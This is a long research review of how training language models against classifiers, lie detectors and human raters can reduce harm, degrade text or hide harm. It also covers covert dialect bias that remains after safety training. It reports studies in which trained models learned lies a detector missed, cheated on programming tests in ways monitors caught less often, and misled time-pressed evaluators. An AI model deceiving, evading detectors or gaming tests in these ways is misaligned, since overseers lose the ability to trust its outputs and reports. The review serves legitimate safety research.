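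With the payoff and β = 0.5, flags fall by more than three-quarters while harm nearly doubles. The weaker penalty makes the outcome much worse because coded harm now has the highest total reward (2.5, compared with −0.1 for safe answers) and the penalty does less to limit the shift towards it. Including the classifier still results in less harm than training on the payoff alone, which would bring harm to 93% at β = 1 and over 99% at β = 0.5.

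The result depends heavily on the assumption that all answers of a kind get the same penalty. In the experiment with Alibaba's moderation classifier, the simpler reward was a yes-or-no verdict on each response. Under that reward, the 5% of plainly worded harmful answers that the classifier misses would get no penalty. With the payoff and β = 0.5, 95% of answers would be harmful, about two-thirds of those harmful answers would be in plain words, and the classifier would flag fewer than one answer in a thousand.

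That calculation assumes that the model can learn exactly which plain answers the classifier misses. The model may well learn to write more of these answers if they have something in common, such as an unusual format. If the misses are random, there is little to learn, and the result should be closer to what the table shows. A blind spot can therefore matter even if the model never uses anything we would call coded language.

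### When the example produces evasive drift

The case with 75% harm depends on four conditions. Changing any one of them is enough to prevent that outcome.

1. Harm earns a payoff that survives the penalty. Without a payoff, harm falls to 0.7%.
2. The classifier has a blind spot. If it caught 95% of coded harm too, total harm would fall to 2.4%.
3. The starting model supplies coded answers to select from. If they began at one in a million, with plain harm making up the difference, total harm would also be 2.4%.
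4. Training optimises hard enough against a classifier that doesn't change. With β = 5, harm would fall only to 33%, nearly all of it still in plain words.

Harm ends up above its original 40% only if the payoff exceeds about 2.2 at β = 0.5, or about 3.6 at β = 1. Smaller payoffs can still leave more harm than one would infer from the flags.

Optimisation favours coded answers only if they also get a high reward, so the disguises to worry about are those that the scorer can decode and the classifier can't. People lose readers when they write in code, and a scorer that rewards helpfulness might similarly fail to decode a coded answer or rate it as less useful. If harmful coded answers got a reward of 1 instead of 3, total harm in the last row of the table would be about 7%, not 75%.

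The rarity of coded answers before training protects the developer only up to a point. Coded answers that start at one in a million would become as common as safe ones at a β of about 0.2. DeepSeek used a β of 0.001, but its rewards were on a different scale, so the two values are not directly comparable. The formula also describes the best possible policy, which training may never reach because it can only reinforce answers that the model writes. If training samples 16 answers per question, an answer that starts at 1% will turn up for about one question in seven, and one that starts at one in a million for about one in 62,500.

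### Why a trait spreads

The policy formula also gives the speed at which each kind of answer gains or loses ground. Let s = 1/β, so that a higher s means more optimisation, and let p be the share of one kind of answer. Differentiating the formula gives

dp/ds = p × (its reward − the average reward).

In the example with the payoff, the average reward at the start is about −0.7. Coded harm scores 3.2 above that average, safe answers score 0.6 above it and plain harm scores 1.0 below it. Coded harm therefore grows fastest relative to its size, but it starts so small that the share of safe answers increases by more at first. Total harm falls to about 23% at β = 1.3, then rises. A developer who checked the model at that point would find less harm and fewer flags, and would see no sign that harm would triple under further optimisation.

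In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research address the general question of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. They introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures on a trait, and test it across several training set-ups. They hope such measurements will give researchers a shared way to compare and test the qualitative arguments that now dominate the subject.

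*Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training makes a model more likely to seek reward, meaning that it aims at whatever its grader will score highly. In the toy mathematical model behind this hypothesis, enough additional variety makes reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out rarer. This could matter for evasive drift because a code that one classifier misses doesn't help against a classifier that detects it, while a habit of working out what the grader will score highly could help against both.

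Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which training favours traits that were already common in the starting model. The equation above has the same property, since growth is proportional to p.

It is less clear how often real training produces reward-seeking. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that it increased over one OpenAI training run, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect did not replicate on the open model Olmo 3. Evasive drift doesn't require reward-seeking, because coded answers can become more common without the model reasoning about its grader.

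### How far optimisation can go

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when training continues for too long. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on the results. They then optimised language models against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which they did not use to optimise the language models.

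They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: R = d (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b·log d)

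The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, where the model is no better by the gold standard than before training. The researchers proposed the best-of-n curve after testing n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

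Larger proxies and more training data delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not exploit the proxy more, although the researchers tried only two sizes. The KL penalty acted like stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty limited the damage only by limiting how far the model moved.

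Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, because training moves the answers away from the texts the proxy learned from. This also suggests why leaving a classifier unchanged is a problem. If the developer trains a new proxy k times during optimisation, the second formula predicts a final gold score that is higher by b·d·log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same each time and that the distances add up, which the researchers did not test.

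*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the shape of the curve is better established than the exact equation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. A developer would need such a law to decide how many labels to buy.

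These studies measured the general quality of answers, not harm, so they don't show where the peak would lie for a safety classifier. The proxy and gold models in the 2022 experiments were also built in similar ways and may have made the same errors, in which case the gold score would have understated the decline. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

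## What happened when language models were trained against classifiers?

In the worked example, training removed almost all the harm when harmful answers received no reward, but nearly doubled it when they received enough. Real experiments also differ in how much they rewarded harmful answers, and in who judged the answers afterwards. The choice of judge matters because a classifier's own scores can't show the harm it misses.

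### Lower toxicity, at a cost to minorities

Early studies used toxicity classifiers to make models that only continued a piece of text less toxic. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on web pages. They removed pages with high toxicity scores from its training data. They also had the model write up to four continuations and kept one with a low score, and they tried steering the model's internal state towards less toxic text as it wrote. None of these methods used reinforcement learning, and the model never received a reward for a toxic continuation.

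The scores fell steeply. Before treatment, for 44% of harmless openings, Perspective rated at least one of 25 continuations as probably toxic. With the strictest filtering of the training data and selection among the outputs, that figure fell to 1%. For toxic openings, it fell from 87% to 8%.

Human raters confirmed that the text had become less toxic, but they often disagreed with Perspective about the continuations that still scored high. After the strongest treatments, the raters considered most of these continuations harmless. When the model was trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30% of its continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

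Evasive drift would produce the opposite disagreement, with people finding harm in text that scores low. Welbl and colleagues could not easily find such text, because they deliberately showed raters a disproportionate number of high-scoring continuations. They corrected the averages for this, so the overall drop is probably real. But the correction gave each low-scoring continuation a lot of weight, and the study could have missed a small amount of disguised abuse. They did not look for covert bias, which may appear only across many texts.

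The raters noticed little change in how grammatical or comprehensible the continuations were. But filtering the training data made the model worse at predicting harmless text. With the strictest filter, it predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its predictions worsened more for sentences about actresses than about actors, and more for sentences about ethnic minorities than about European Americans. They also worsened more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in the English more typical of white Americans.

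Xu, Pathak and colleagues found the same pattern in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), after using four methods to detoxify GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One steering method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless ones that mentioned minority identities. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high under the strongest setting of another method.

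Crowdworkers compared the treated models' continuations with GPT-2's own. They found the text less toxic with all four methods but usually rated the writing as worse, especially when the opening was in African-American English. The treated models tended to change the subject after those openings.

Xu and colleagues trace the damage to the labels. People who label comments often mistake African-American English for abuse, and many abusive comments attack minorities. A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat the dialect and the names of minority groups as signs of toxicity. The models in both studies therefore inherited the classifiers' false positives. Neither study found that the models had learned to exploit the classifiers' blind spots.

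### Bland answers

Reinforcement learning against a toxicity classifier can damage text even more obviously. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* describes a toy experiment in which a small model had to complete "This man is a" with two tokens (words or pieces of words). The classifier supplied the reward, with no KL penalty. The researchers added a step that searched for low-scoring completions and made them less likely. By the end, typical completions were "member member" and "contributor contributor".

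The paper attributes the repetition to a quirk of the classifier and the lack of a KL penalty. With a very strong penalty, the model wrote "good man", "world leader" and "college professor" instead. Toxic completions received no reward in this experiment, and the researchers counted them using a short list of tokens, mostly swear words. That list would miss a subtle insult, but "member member" isn't an insult, so the training had made the text useless without hiding anything harmful in it.

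Ordinary reinforcement learning, without the extra search, quickly made swear words less likely and then almost stopped improving. It directly lowers the probability of a bad completion only when the model writes one, and the model soon wrote very few. The rare harmful answers that remain may therefore be ones the model seldom produced during training, whether or not the classifier could have recognised them.

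The researchers also trained two small chatbots with general-purpose reward models. They counted an answer as bad if the reward model scored it below a threshold, so the count excluded any harm the reward model missed. In the published samples, the chatbots generally avoid harmful requests and still answer ordinary ones. But the smaller chatbot's answers were limited to 20 tokens. When asked how to steal a friend's car, it calls the question fascinating, says it has no personal experiences or emotions, and stops after the word "but".

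### Lies that a detector misses

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) deliberately rewarded harm that went undetected. They built a dataset of 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question and two answers. One answer is true, and the background facts directly contradict the other. In one example, an app has mistakenly recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the false answer is that nothing has.

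The lie detector was a simple classifier that classified answers from the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, as it processed them. It always used the original model's activity, even when a newly trained model had written the answer, so a model in training could get past it only by changing the text, as with an ordinary text classifier.

The researchers assigned 2 points to a lie that the detector missed, 1 point to the truth and −1 to a lie that it caught. This imitates a company whose cheap labellers prefer the false answer unless the detector flags it for an expert to review. Simulated labellers used these points to choose between a true and a false answer, and preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. The researchers then trained a reward model on these choices.

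Suppose that the detector has recall R and that a model's lies are no harder to catch than those in the collection. A lie then earns, on average,

2(1 − R) − R = 2 − 3R.

This is less than the 1 point for telling the truth whenever R is above one third. All the detectors discussed here had a higher recall than that, so a model could gain by lying only if its lies were unusually hard to detect.

Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. GRPO, the kind of reinforcement learning DeepSeek used, trains the model on its own answers. DPO adjusts the model directly to fit labellers' choices between existing answers, without having it generate new ones. They used GPT-4o to check the results against the background facts, and its judgments matched human labels 91% of the time. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions.

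| Training method | Detector's recall | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original Llama model lied in about 22% of its answers, so GRPO with the better detector probably made it more honest. The exact size of that improvement is uncertain because GPT-4o also made mistakes.

GRPO with the weaker detector produced evasive drift. At 57% recall, ordinary lies would have earned 0.29 points on average, yet the model lied almost every time, and the detector missed nearly all of its lies. If the detector caught 57% of the original model's lies, it would have flagged about an eighth of that model's answers. After training, it flagged almost none, even though the model lied four times as often.

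Many of the lies still scored just under the detector's threshold, or at least well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them but also flagged more truthful answers. This partly supports Ball and Haupt's argument that training against a filter pushes answers towards its threshold.

### What decided between honesty and evasion

With GRPO, models switched abruptly from honesty to lying once the detector's recall dropped below a certain level, and the share of lies rose to over 85%. The paper gives this level as about 60%, 70% or 75% in different places, partly because the researchers tried two kinds of reward model.

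One likely reason for the jump is that a better detector leaves the reward model fewer undetected lies to learn from. At 95% recall, the detector misses only one in twenty of the lies in the training data. The reward model then has little evidence about what distinguishes these lies, and tends to score them as if the detector had caught them. In one set of runs, the reward model correctly identified about 55% of the undetected lies when the detector's recall was 70%, and about 35% when it was 88%. Over the same increase in recall, the share of lies in the trained model's answers fell from about 90% to about 25%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's accuracy alone explains such a large difference.

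Those runs used a reward model that learned the points directly, not just the labellers' choices. This led to more deception, even though the reward model should have scored answers better. The trained models became honest only when the detector's recall exceeded about 75%, compared with about 60% under the usual reward model. Honesty therefore depended partly on the reward model being too crude to learn the detector's blind spot. A larger reward model might find the blind spot from fewer examples, although detectors also improved when they read the activity of larger models.

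The KL penalty mattered much more with a mediocre detector (68% recall) than with a better one (91%). At 68% recall, a strong penalty kept lies close to zero because it held the model near its mostly honest starting point. With the penalty coefficient β below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. With β at 0.001, training both hid the lies and ruined the text. Every answer began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest" and continued with a vague reference to the subject.

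DPO models lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic levels of recall, and weakening the KL penalty had little effect on them. As recall fell, they lied gradually more often, much as the labellers increasingly preferred lies. They seem to have learned roughly how popular lying was, but not which lies would succeed. GRPO let the model learn which lies would succeed by giving it eight attempts at each question and scoring each one separately.

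The experiment met the four conditions for evasive drift, and either a better detector or a stronger penalty was enough to prevent the drift. The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers chose the rewards. A real labeller might not prefer false answers so consistently, and real answers have other qualities that affect their scores. The collection also contains only lies that the background facts plainly contradict, so the results may not carry over to misleading answers that are technically true.

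### Rewarding harm openly

Training can also reward answers that the scorer recognises as harmful. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow five written rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then used reinforcement learning, with language models scoring the answers, to reward the model for answering harmful requests written as maths problems. The model still had to refuse the same requests in plain words. Because the scoring was designed to reward harmful answers, this experiment doesn't test whether a model learns to evade a classifier.

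The original gpt-oss-20b, which had not been trained on the rules, gave harmful answers to 8% of new requests in maths form. After 60 steps of reinforcement learning, it did so for 82%. The models trained on the rules had reached 60% by then, and after 120 steps they were about as harmful as gpt-oss-20b. When the researchers kept rewarding rule-following on other prompts, the figure was still 65%. Teaching the reasons behind the rules made little difference.

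Gpt-oss-20b's answers to harmful requests written in plain words hardly changed. Because the code was in the requests, a safety test that used only plain requests would have missed almost all of the new behaviour, even though the answers were openly harmful.

Before 92% of the harmful answers from the models trained on the rules, the written reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply. For example, one model's reasoning described a shiv, a makeshift knife, as "just a small weapon". Gpt-oss-20b's reasoning included such an argument before only 34% of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as a standard maths problem. It still became about as harmful, so these arguments may not have been necessary for the behaviour.

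The researchers had not rewarded or penalised the reasoning, and a monitor could have spotted these excuses. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning teaches the model to hide its intent.

In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for cheating on programming tasks, for example by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. Gpt-oss-20b's cheating rate on one set of new tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The models trained on the rules also learned to cheat. On another set of tasks, monitoring programs caught a smaller share of these models' cheating than of gpt-oss-20b's, apparently because these models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to notice.

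The training had not involved a monitor. A fall in a detector's recall after training therefore does not by itself show that the model learned to evade that detector, since the kind of harm may have changed for another reason. Training data can also pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026.

### When people are the scorer

Classifiers learn from human labels, so their blind spots may include errors that people miss too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied two models of about 7 billion parameters that were trained to win human approval. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote short programs.

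For the reading questions, the reward came from models trained on human judgements of either similar answers or chatbot answers in general. The researchers noticed that people usually judged programs by running a few simple tests, so they gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. A wrong answer could therefore get the same reward as a right one if it looked convincing or passed those tests, although nobody intended to reward errors.

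Evaluators then judged the answers without knowing whether the model had written them before or after training. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements. The researchers checked the evaluators' verdicts on reading questions against reliable answers from people who had no time limit, and their verdicts on programs against a full set of tests.

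| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, judgements of chatbots in general | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the answers were correct, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The evaluators had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

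After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so the evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One program passed every test that the evaluator had written but 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the version before training.

Training on actual correctness instead made the answers correct more often, and the remaining wrong ones misled people far less. This suggests that much of the problem came from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

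Readers of coded language recover a hidden meaning, but these errors mislead the person who asked the question, through the same argument that earned the model its reward. For a developer, this can be worse than a code, because reading the answers that a classifier passed may not reveal the harm.

Wen and colleagues also tried a method that detects flawed programs from a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write such programs, with a ROC-AUC of 0.993, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval. Detectors that do well on harm created for an experiment may fail on harm that emerges from ordinary training. This is also a reason to be cautious about the detector in Cundy and Gleave's study.

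The models were small and the evaluators worked under time pressure, so the percentages say little about current chatbots or careful expert review.

### Less harm, degraded text or hidden harm

The outcomes overlap, since a model can become less harmful and also write worse text. The table includes the experiment with Alibaba's moderation classifier. That experiment used reinforcement learning to train a model directly against a harm classifier.

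| Experiment | Could harm earn a reward? | Judge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welbl and colleagues | No | Human raters | Less harm, but worse prediction of harmless text, especially by or about minorities |
| Xu and colleagues | No | Crowdworkers | Less harm, degraded text |
| Toy experiment with two tokens | No | List of tokens | Fewer swear words, degraded text |
| Alibaba's classifier, reward for safety only | No | Other models | Less harm, many more refusals |
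| Alibaba's classifier, mixed reward | Possibly, through helpfulness | Other models | Less harm, perhaps some of it hidden |
| Cundy and Gleave, 95% recall | Yes, if undetected | GPT-4o | Less harm |
| Cundy and Gleave, 57% recall | Yes, if undetected | GPT-4o | Hidden harm |
| Khursheed and colleagues, maths requests | Yes, openly | Language models | More harm, visible in the answers |
| Wen and colleagues | Yes, if errors were convincing | Paid evaluators, checked against reliable answers | Hidden errors |

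The clear cases of hidden harm all come from experiments in which undetected harm could earn a reward. This is consistent with the theory, but the studies also differed in how they trained the model. The detoxification methods of 2021 did not let the model learn by trial and error what scored well. They might not have produced evasive drift even if harm had been rewarded, just as DPO did not produce much of it when lies were rewarded.

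A fairer test would train the same model against the same classifier with and without an incentive to produce harmful output. Alibaba's developers came closest when they added a reward for helpfulness. Harm fell with or without the added reward, but the two judges disagreed about how much remained with it, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the incentive led to hidden harm.

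## Has safety training removed bias or made it less visible?

Current chatbots rarely write openly racist answers, because developers train them on human feedback and raters tend to reject such answers. But the models may not treat people any more equally than before, just as someone who swaps an insulting word for a polite one may think no better of the people it describes.

Overt bias is bias in what a model says about a group that the prompt names. A test for it might ask the model to describe African Americans, or to say whether it agrees that women are bad at managing people. Covert bias is bias in how a model treats people whom the prompt identifies only indirectly, for example by their dialect. A test for it leaves out the group's name, or asks for something that doesn't look like an opinion about the group.

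### One tweet in two dialects

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, used 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation has "I am" for "I be". The researchers put each version into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded how probable the model considered adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent". An adjective's score is the average, over tweets and prompts, of

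log [P(adjective | African American version) / P(adjective | Standard version)].

If "lazy" had a probability of 0.2% after the first version and 0.1% after the second, the score would be log 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means the dialect made no difference. The researchers also ran the test on unrelated tweets in the two dialects, with similar results.

The study tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models linked African American English most with jobs such as cook and guard, and least with jobs such as professor and economist. In imaginary trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for Standard English. For defendants already guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases, respectively. No court decides cases this way, so the size of these gaps means little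 outside the experiment. Their direction is more informative, because every model tested on convictions showed a gap in the same direction. Experiments with Appalachian English and misspelled text also suggested that the models were not simply rating all non-standard writing lower.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which was trained without it, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. They rated the five adjectives that each model linked most strongly with African Americans, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

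| How the prompt identified the group | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| By name | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| By dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The journal version prints the first figure without its minus sign, but the negative value in the preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, fits the reported statistics better. GPT-3.5's top adjectives included "brilliant" and "imaginative" when the prompt named the group, but "lazy" and "dirty" when only the dialect identified the speaker.

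The change in the second row is not statistically significant, but covert bias may still have changed. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the true change could be anything from a worsening of about 0.3 to an improvement of about 0.55. Even an improvement of 0.55 would be less than half of the improvement in the first row. The comparison also uses only one pair of models, which may have differed in more than human feedback.

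### Which word goes with which group

*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies models that do well on overt bias tests. When a question gave too little information to choose between two people, GPT-4 said so 98% of the time. The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with good or bad words. They gave the model a shuffled list of words and asked it to write one of two group labels after each.

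Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one example, GPT-4 had to write "girl" or "boy" after 14 school subjects. It put "girl" after seven, five of them humanities or arts, and "boy" after the other seven, five of them sciences. The bias score adds the two stereotyped shares, 5/7 and 5/7, and subtracts 1, which gives 0.43. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype. With "black" and "white" as the labels, GPT-4 scored 1 because it put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

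"Black" and "white" are also colours, and *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this double meaning matters. It compares Meta's Llama 3 70B before and after the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. Both versions learned from the same original text, so this comparison is cleaner than the one between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. After the training, agreement with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons or negative words fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. But when the model had to pair the words itself, the share of pairings that put "black" with the negative word rose from 64.1% to 91.4% (50% would be neutral).

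The rise seems to depend on the double meaning. When the prompts used names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake", the trained model made the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time. When the prompts explicitly defined the words as colours, it did so 93.6% of the time, almost the same rate as with the bare words.

Sun and colleagues then studied the smaller Llama 3 8B by copying its internal activity for "black" or "white" from a pairing task into a question about whether a word referred to race or colour. Activity from the trained model pushed the answer towards colour, while activity from the base model didn't strongly favour either answer. They suggest that the trained model's safeguards respond to race, so a prompt that the model processes as being about colour doesn't trigger them.

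If that is right, it is debatable whether the 91.4% figure measures racial bias. The paper counts a pairing as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That is a reasonable standard for judging harm to readers, but it doesn't show that training made the model treat Black people worse, and the result for names suggests it didn't.

Making the model more aware of race reduced the bias. Fine-tuning the 8B model on 431 examples that treated "black" and "white" as racial terms cut stereotyped pairings from 97.3% to 42.4% and also reduced agreement with openly biased statements. But some versions failed to give a clear answer about 17% of the time, compared with 0.7% before.

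### Newer models

Dialect bias has persisted in later models. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT model rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits. When the models rated each tweet alone, the Standard English versions got more favorable ratings on nearly every trait, mostly by small to moderate amounts. The gaps were largest for traits like "articulate" and "unsophisticated", which partly describe how formal a text is. The gaps grew when the models saw both versions together, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3.

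Naming the dialect in the prompt reduced the gaps somewhat for two of the models when they rated tweets one at a time, but widened them for two when the tweets appeared side by side. If safeguards responded reliably to a named dialect, we would expect smaller gaps in both cases.

Two other replications used sentences written for the experiments. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) collected 144,402 responses from 19 models to 35 matched pairs of texts. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) used only three models and 15 pairs. Its models often inferred little schooling and a working-class background from the African American English versions, but answered that they could not tell from the Standard English versions.

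A model's word associations depend on whether it reasons before it answers. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the test for 15 of the stereotypes that Bai and colleagues studied.

| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, compared with o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
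| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning had its largest effect on associations between race and guilt. It had almost no effect on associations with skin tone, where "dark" and "light" have other common meanings. This fits the idea that models correct for a stereotype when they recognise it. Reasoning also did not change non-social associations, such as the link between "cause" and unpleasant events. Apsel and Jones caution that the reasoning models may be less biased or may only score better on this test.

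Training seems to remove some bias. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are" (*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, 2024). Nearly all the base models favoured their own group and disparaged others, but only some of the models with further training did.

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, argue that training moves bias from obvious tests to subtle ones. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI security products. Some of their figures don't fit the argument. When seven recent models agreed to choose between groups for a position or resource, they picked the stereotyped option 98% of the time, compared with 82% in the subtler task of completing sentences. The models' refusals are more revealing, since they declined to attach a negative description to a racial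 group in 13.6% of cases but a positive one in only 3.4%. They were also more willing to call a high caste pure than a low caste polluted, although both answers express the same ranking.

### Do associations predict decisions?

A model that writes "boy" after "physics" may still treat male and female applicants alike. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, who found no reliable correlation between internal measures of bias and biased behaviour across hundreds of trained models. According to *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), such early studies mostly examined older word representations, and some later work with prompted models found stronger links between bias measures and behaviour. *RPAM* (2026) reports that a new association measure is a good predictor of what models write,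 but its comparisons include ratings of how similar or pleasant words are, which are very different from decisions about people.

*Could you be wrong* (2025) raises the separate problem that ChatGPT may have taken a word-pairing task as a request for stereotypes. ChatGPT gave this explanation when asked whether its pairings might be wrong. A model's account of its own answer is weak evidence, but this one is plausible because the task offers few other grounds for choosing.

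Bai and colleagues tested directly whether GPT-4's word associations predict its decisions. They had it pair words and then make a related decision, such as which of Ben and Julia should lead a workshop on management and which should lead one on weddings. Each 1-point increase in the association score was associated with about 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. However, both tasks were in the same prompt, so the pairings could have influenced the decision. GPT-4 also showed less bias when it judged one person at a time. The researchers recommend using the association test as a first warning, not as proof of discrimination.

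Hiring experiments are closer to real use, and their results often contradict the old stereotypes. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on paired applications. OpenAI's 2023 model favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points, its 2024 model favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and its 2026 model showed no significant gap. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found differences of up to 12% in interview rates after adding details such as a company's name and culture. All of these differences favoured Black and female candidates.

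The results of other audits are less consistent. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes one that used over 360,000 résumés, in which leading models gave lower scores to Black men but higher ones to Black women. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were more likely to hire women but recommended paying them less.

These audits usually signal race through applicants' names, so they don't refute the dialect studies. Llama 3 also avoided the stereotype when given names. A better test, which none of these audits ran, would send the same application with a cover letter in each dialect.

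### Suppression or concealment

Two mechanisms could explain why overt bias fell so much more than covert bias. Under incomplete suppression, training makes the expressions that raters penalise less likely without changing the underlying associations. Under selected concealment, training favours biased behaviour that raters fail to notice, because that behaviour earns more reward. The preprint of the dialect study says that human feedback teaches models to "conceal" their racism, which suggests selected concealment. The journal version says only that human feedback obscures the racism, which is closer to incomplete suppression.

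Safety training can leave some bias in place without the model evading the raters. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps the base model's ratio of probabilities between two answers unless their rewards differ. Suppose a base model gives "lazy" three times the probability of "brilliant", both when a prompt names African Americans and when it is about a speaker of African American English. If raters penalise "lazy" by 3 points in the first case, with β = 1, the ratio there falls from 3 to about 0.15. If they never see the second case and the penalty doesn't carry over to it, the ratio there stays at 3. Even a penalty on "lazy" in every context would lower its probability by a similar factor for speakers of African American English and of standard English, and so leave most of the gap between them.

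Hofmann and colleagues give much the same explanation. They point out that common human feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Two of the older models they tested, RoBERTa and T5, had no training on human feedback, but they also described African Americans favourably when the group was named and unfavourably when it was indicated only by dialect. A gap between overt and covert bias can therefore arise without training on human feedback.

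Selected concealment also requires training to reward the hidden bias. For instance, raters might share a prejudice and prefer answers that fit it as long as the wording is polite. Covert bias should then grow during training, but GPT-3.5 shows no clear increase over GPT-3. Llama 3's word pairings did become more stereotyped, but its internal activity suggests that it had stopped representing race in those prompts. A model that concealed racial bias would have to represent race and act on it.

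*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found that applicants' race and gender changed models' decisions without appearing in their written reasoning, which is closer to what concealment would look like. But every gender bias it detected favoured women, and the race biases mostly favoured minorities, so this is not the old prejudice against those groups made less visible. A model can also leave a factor out of its reasoning even if training never rewarded it for doing so.

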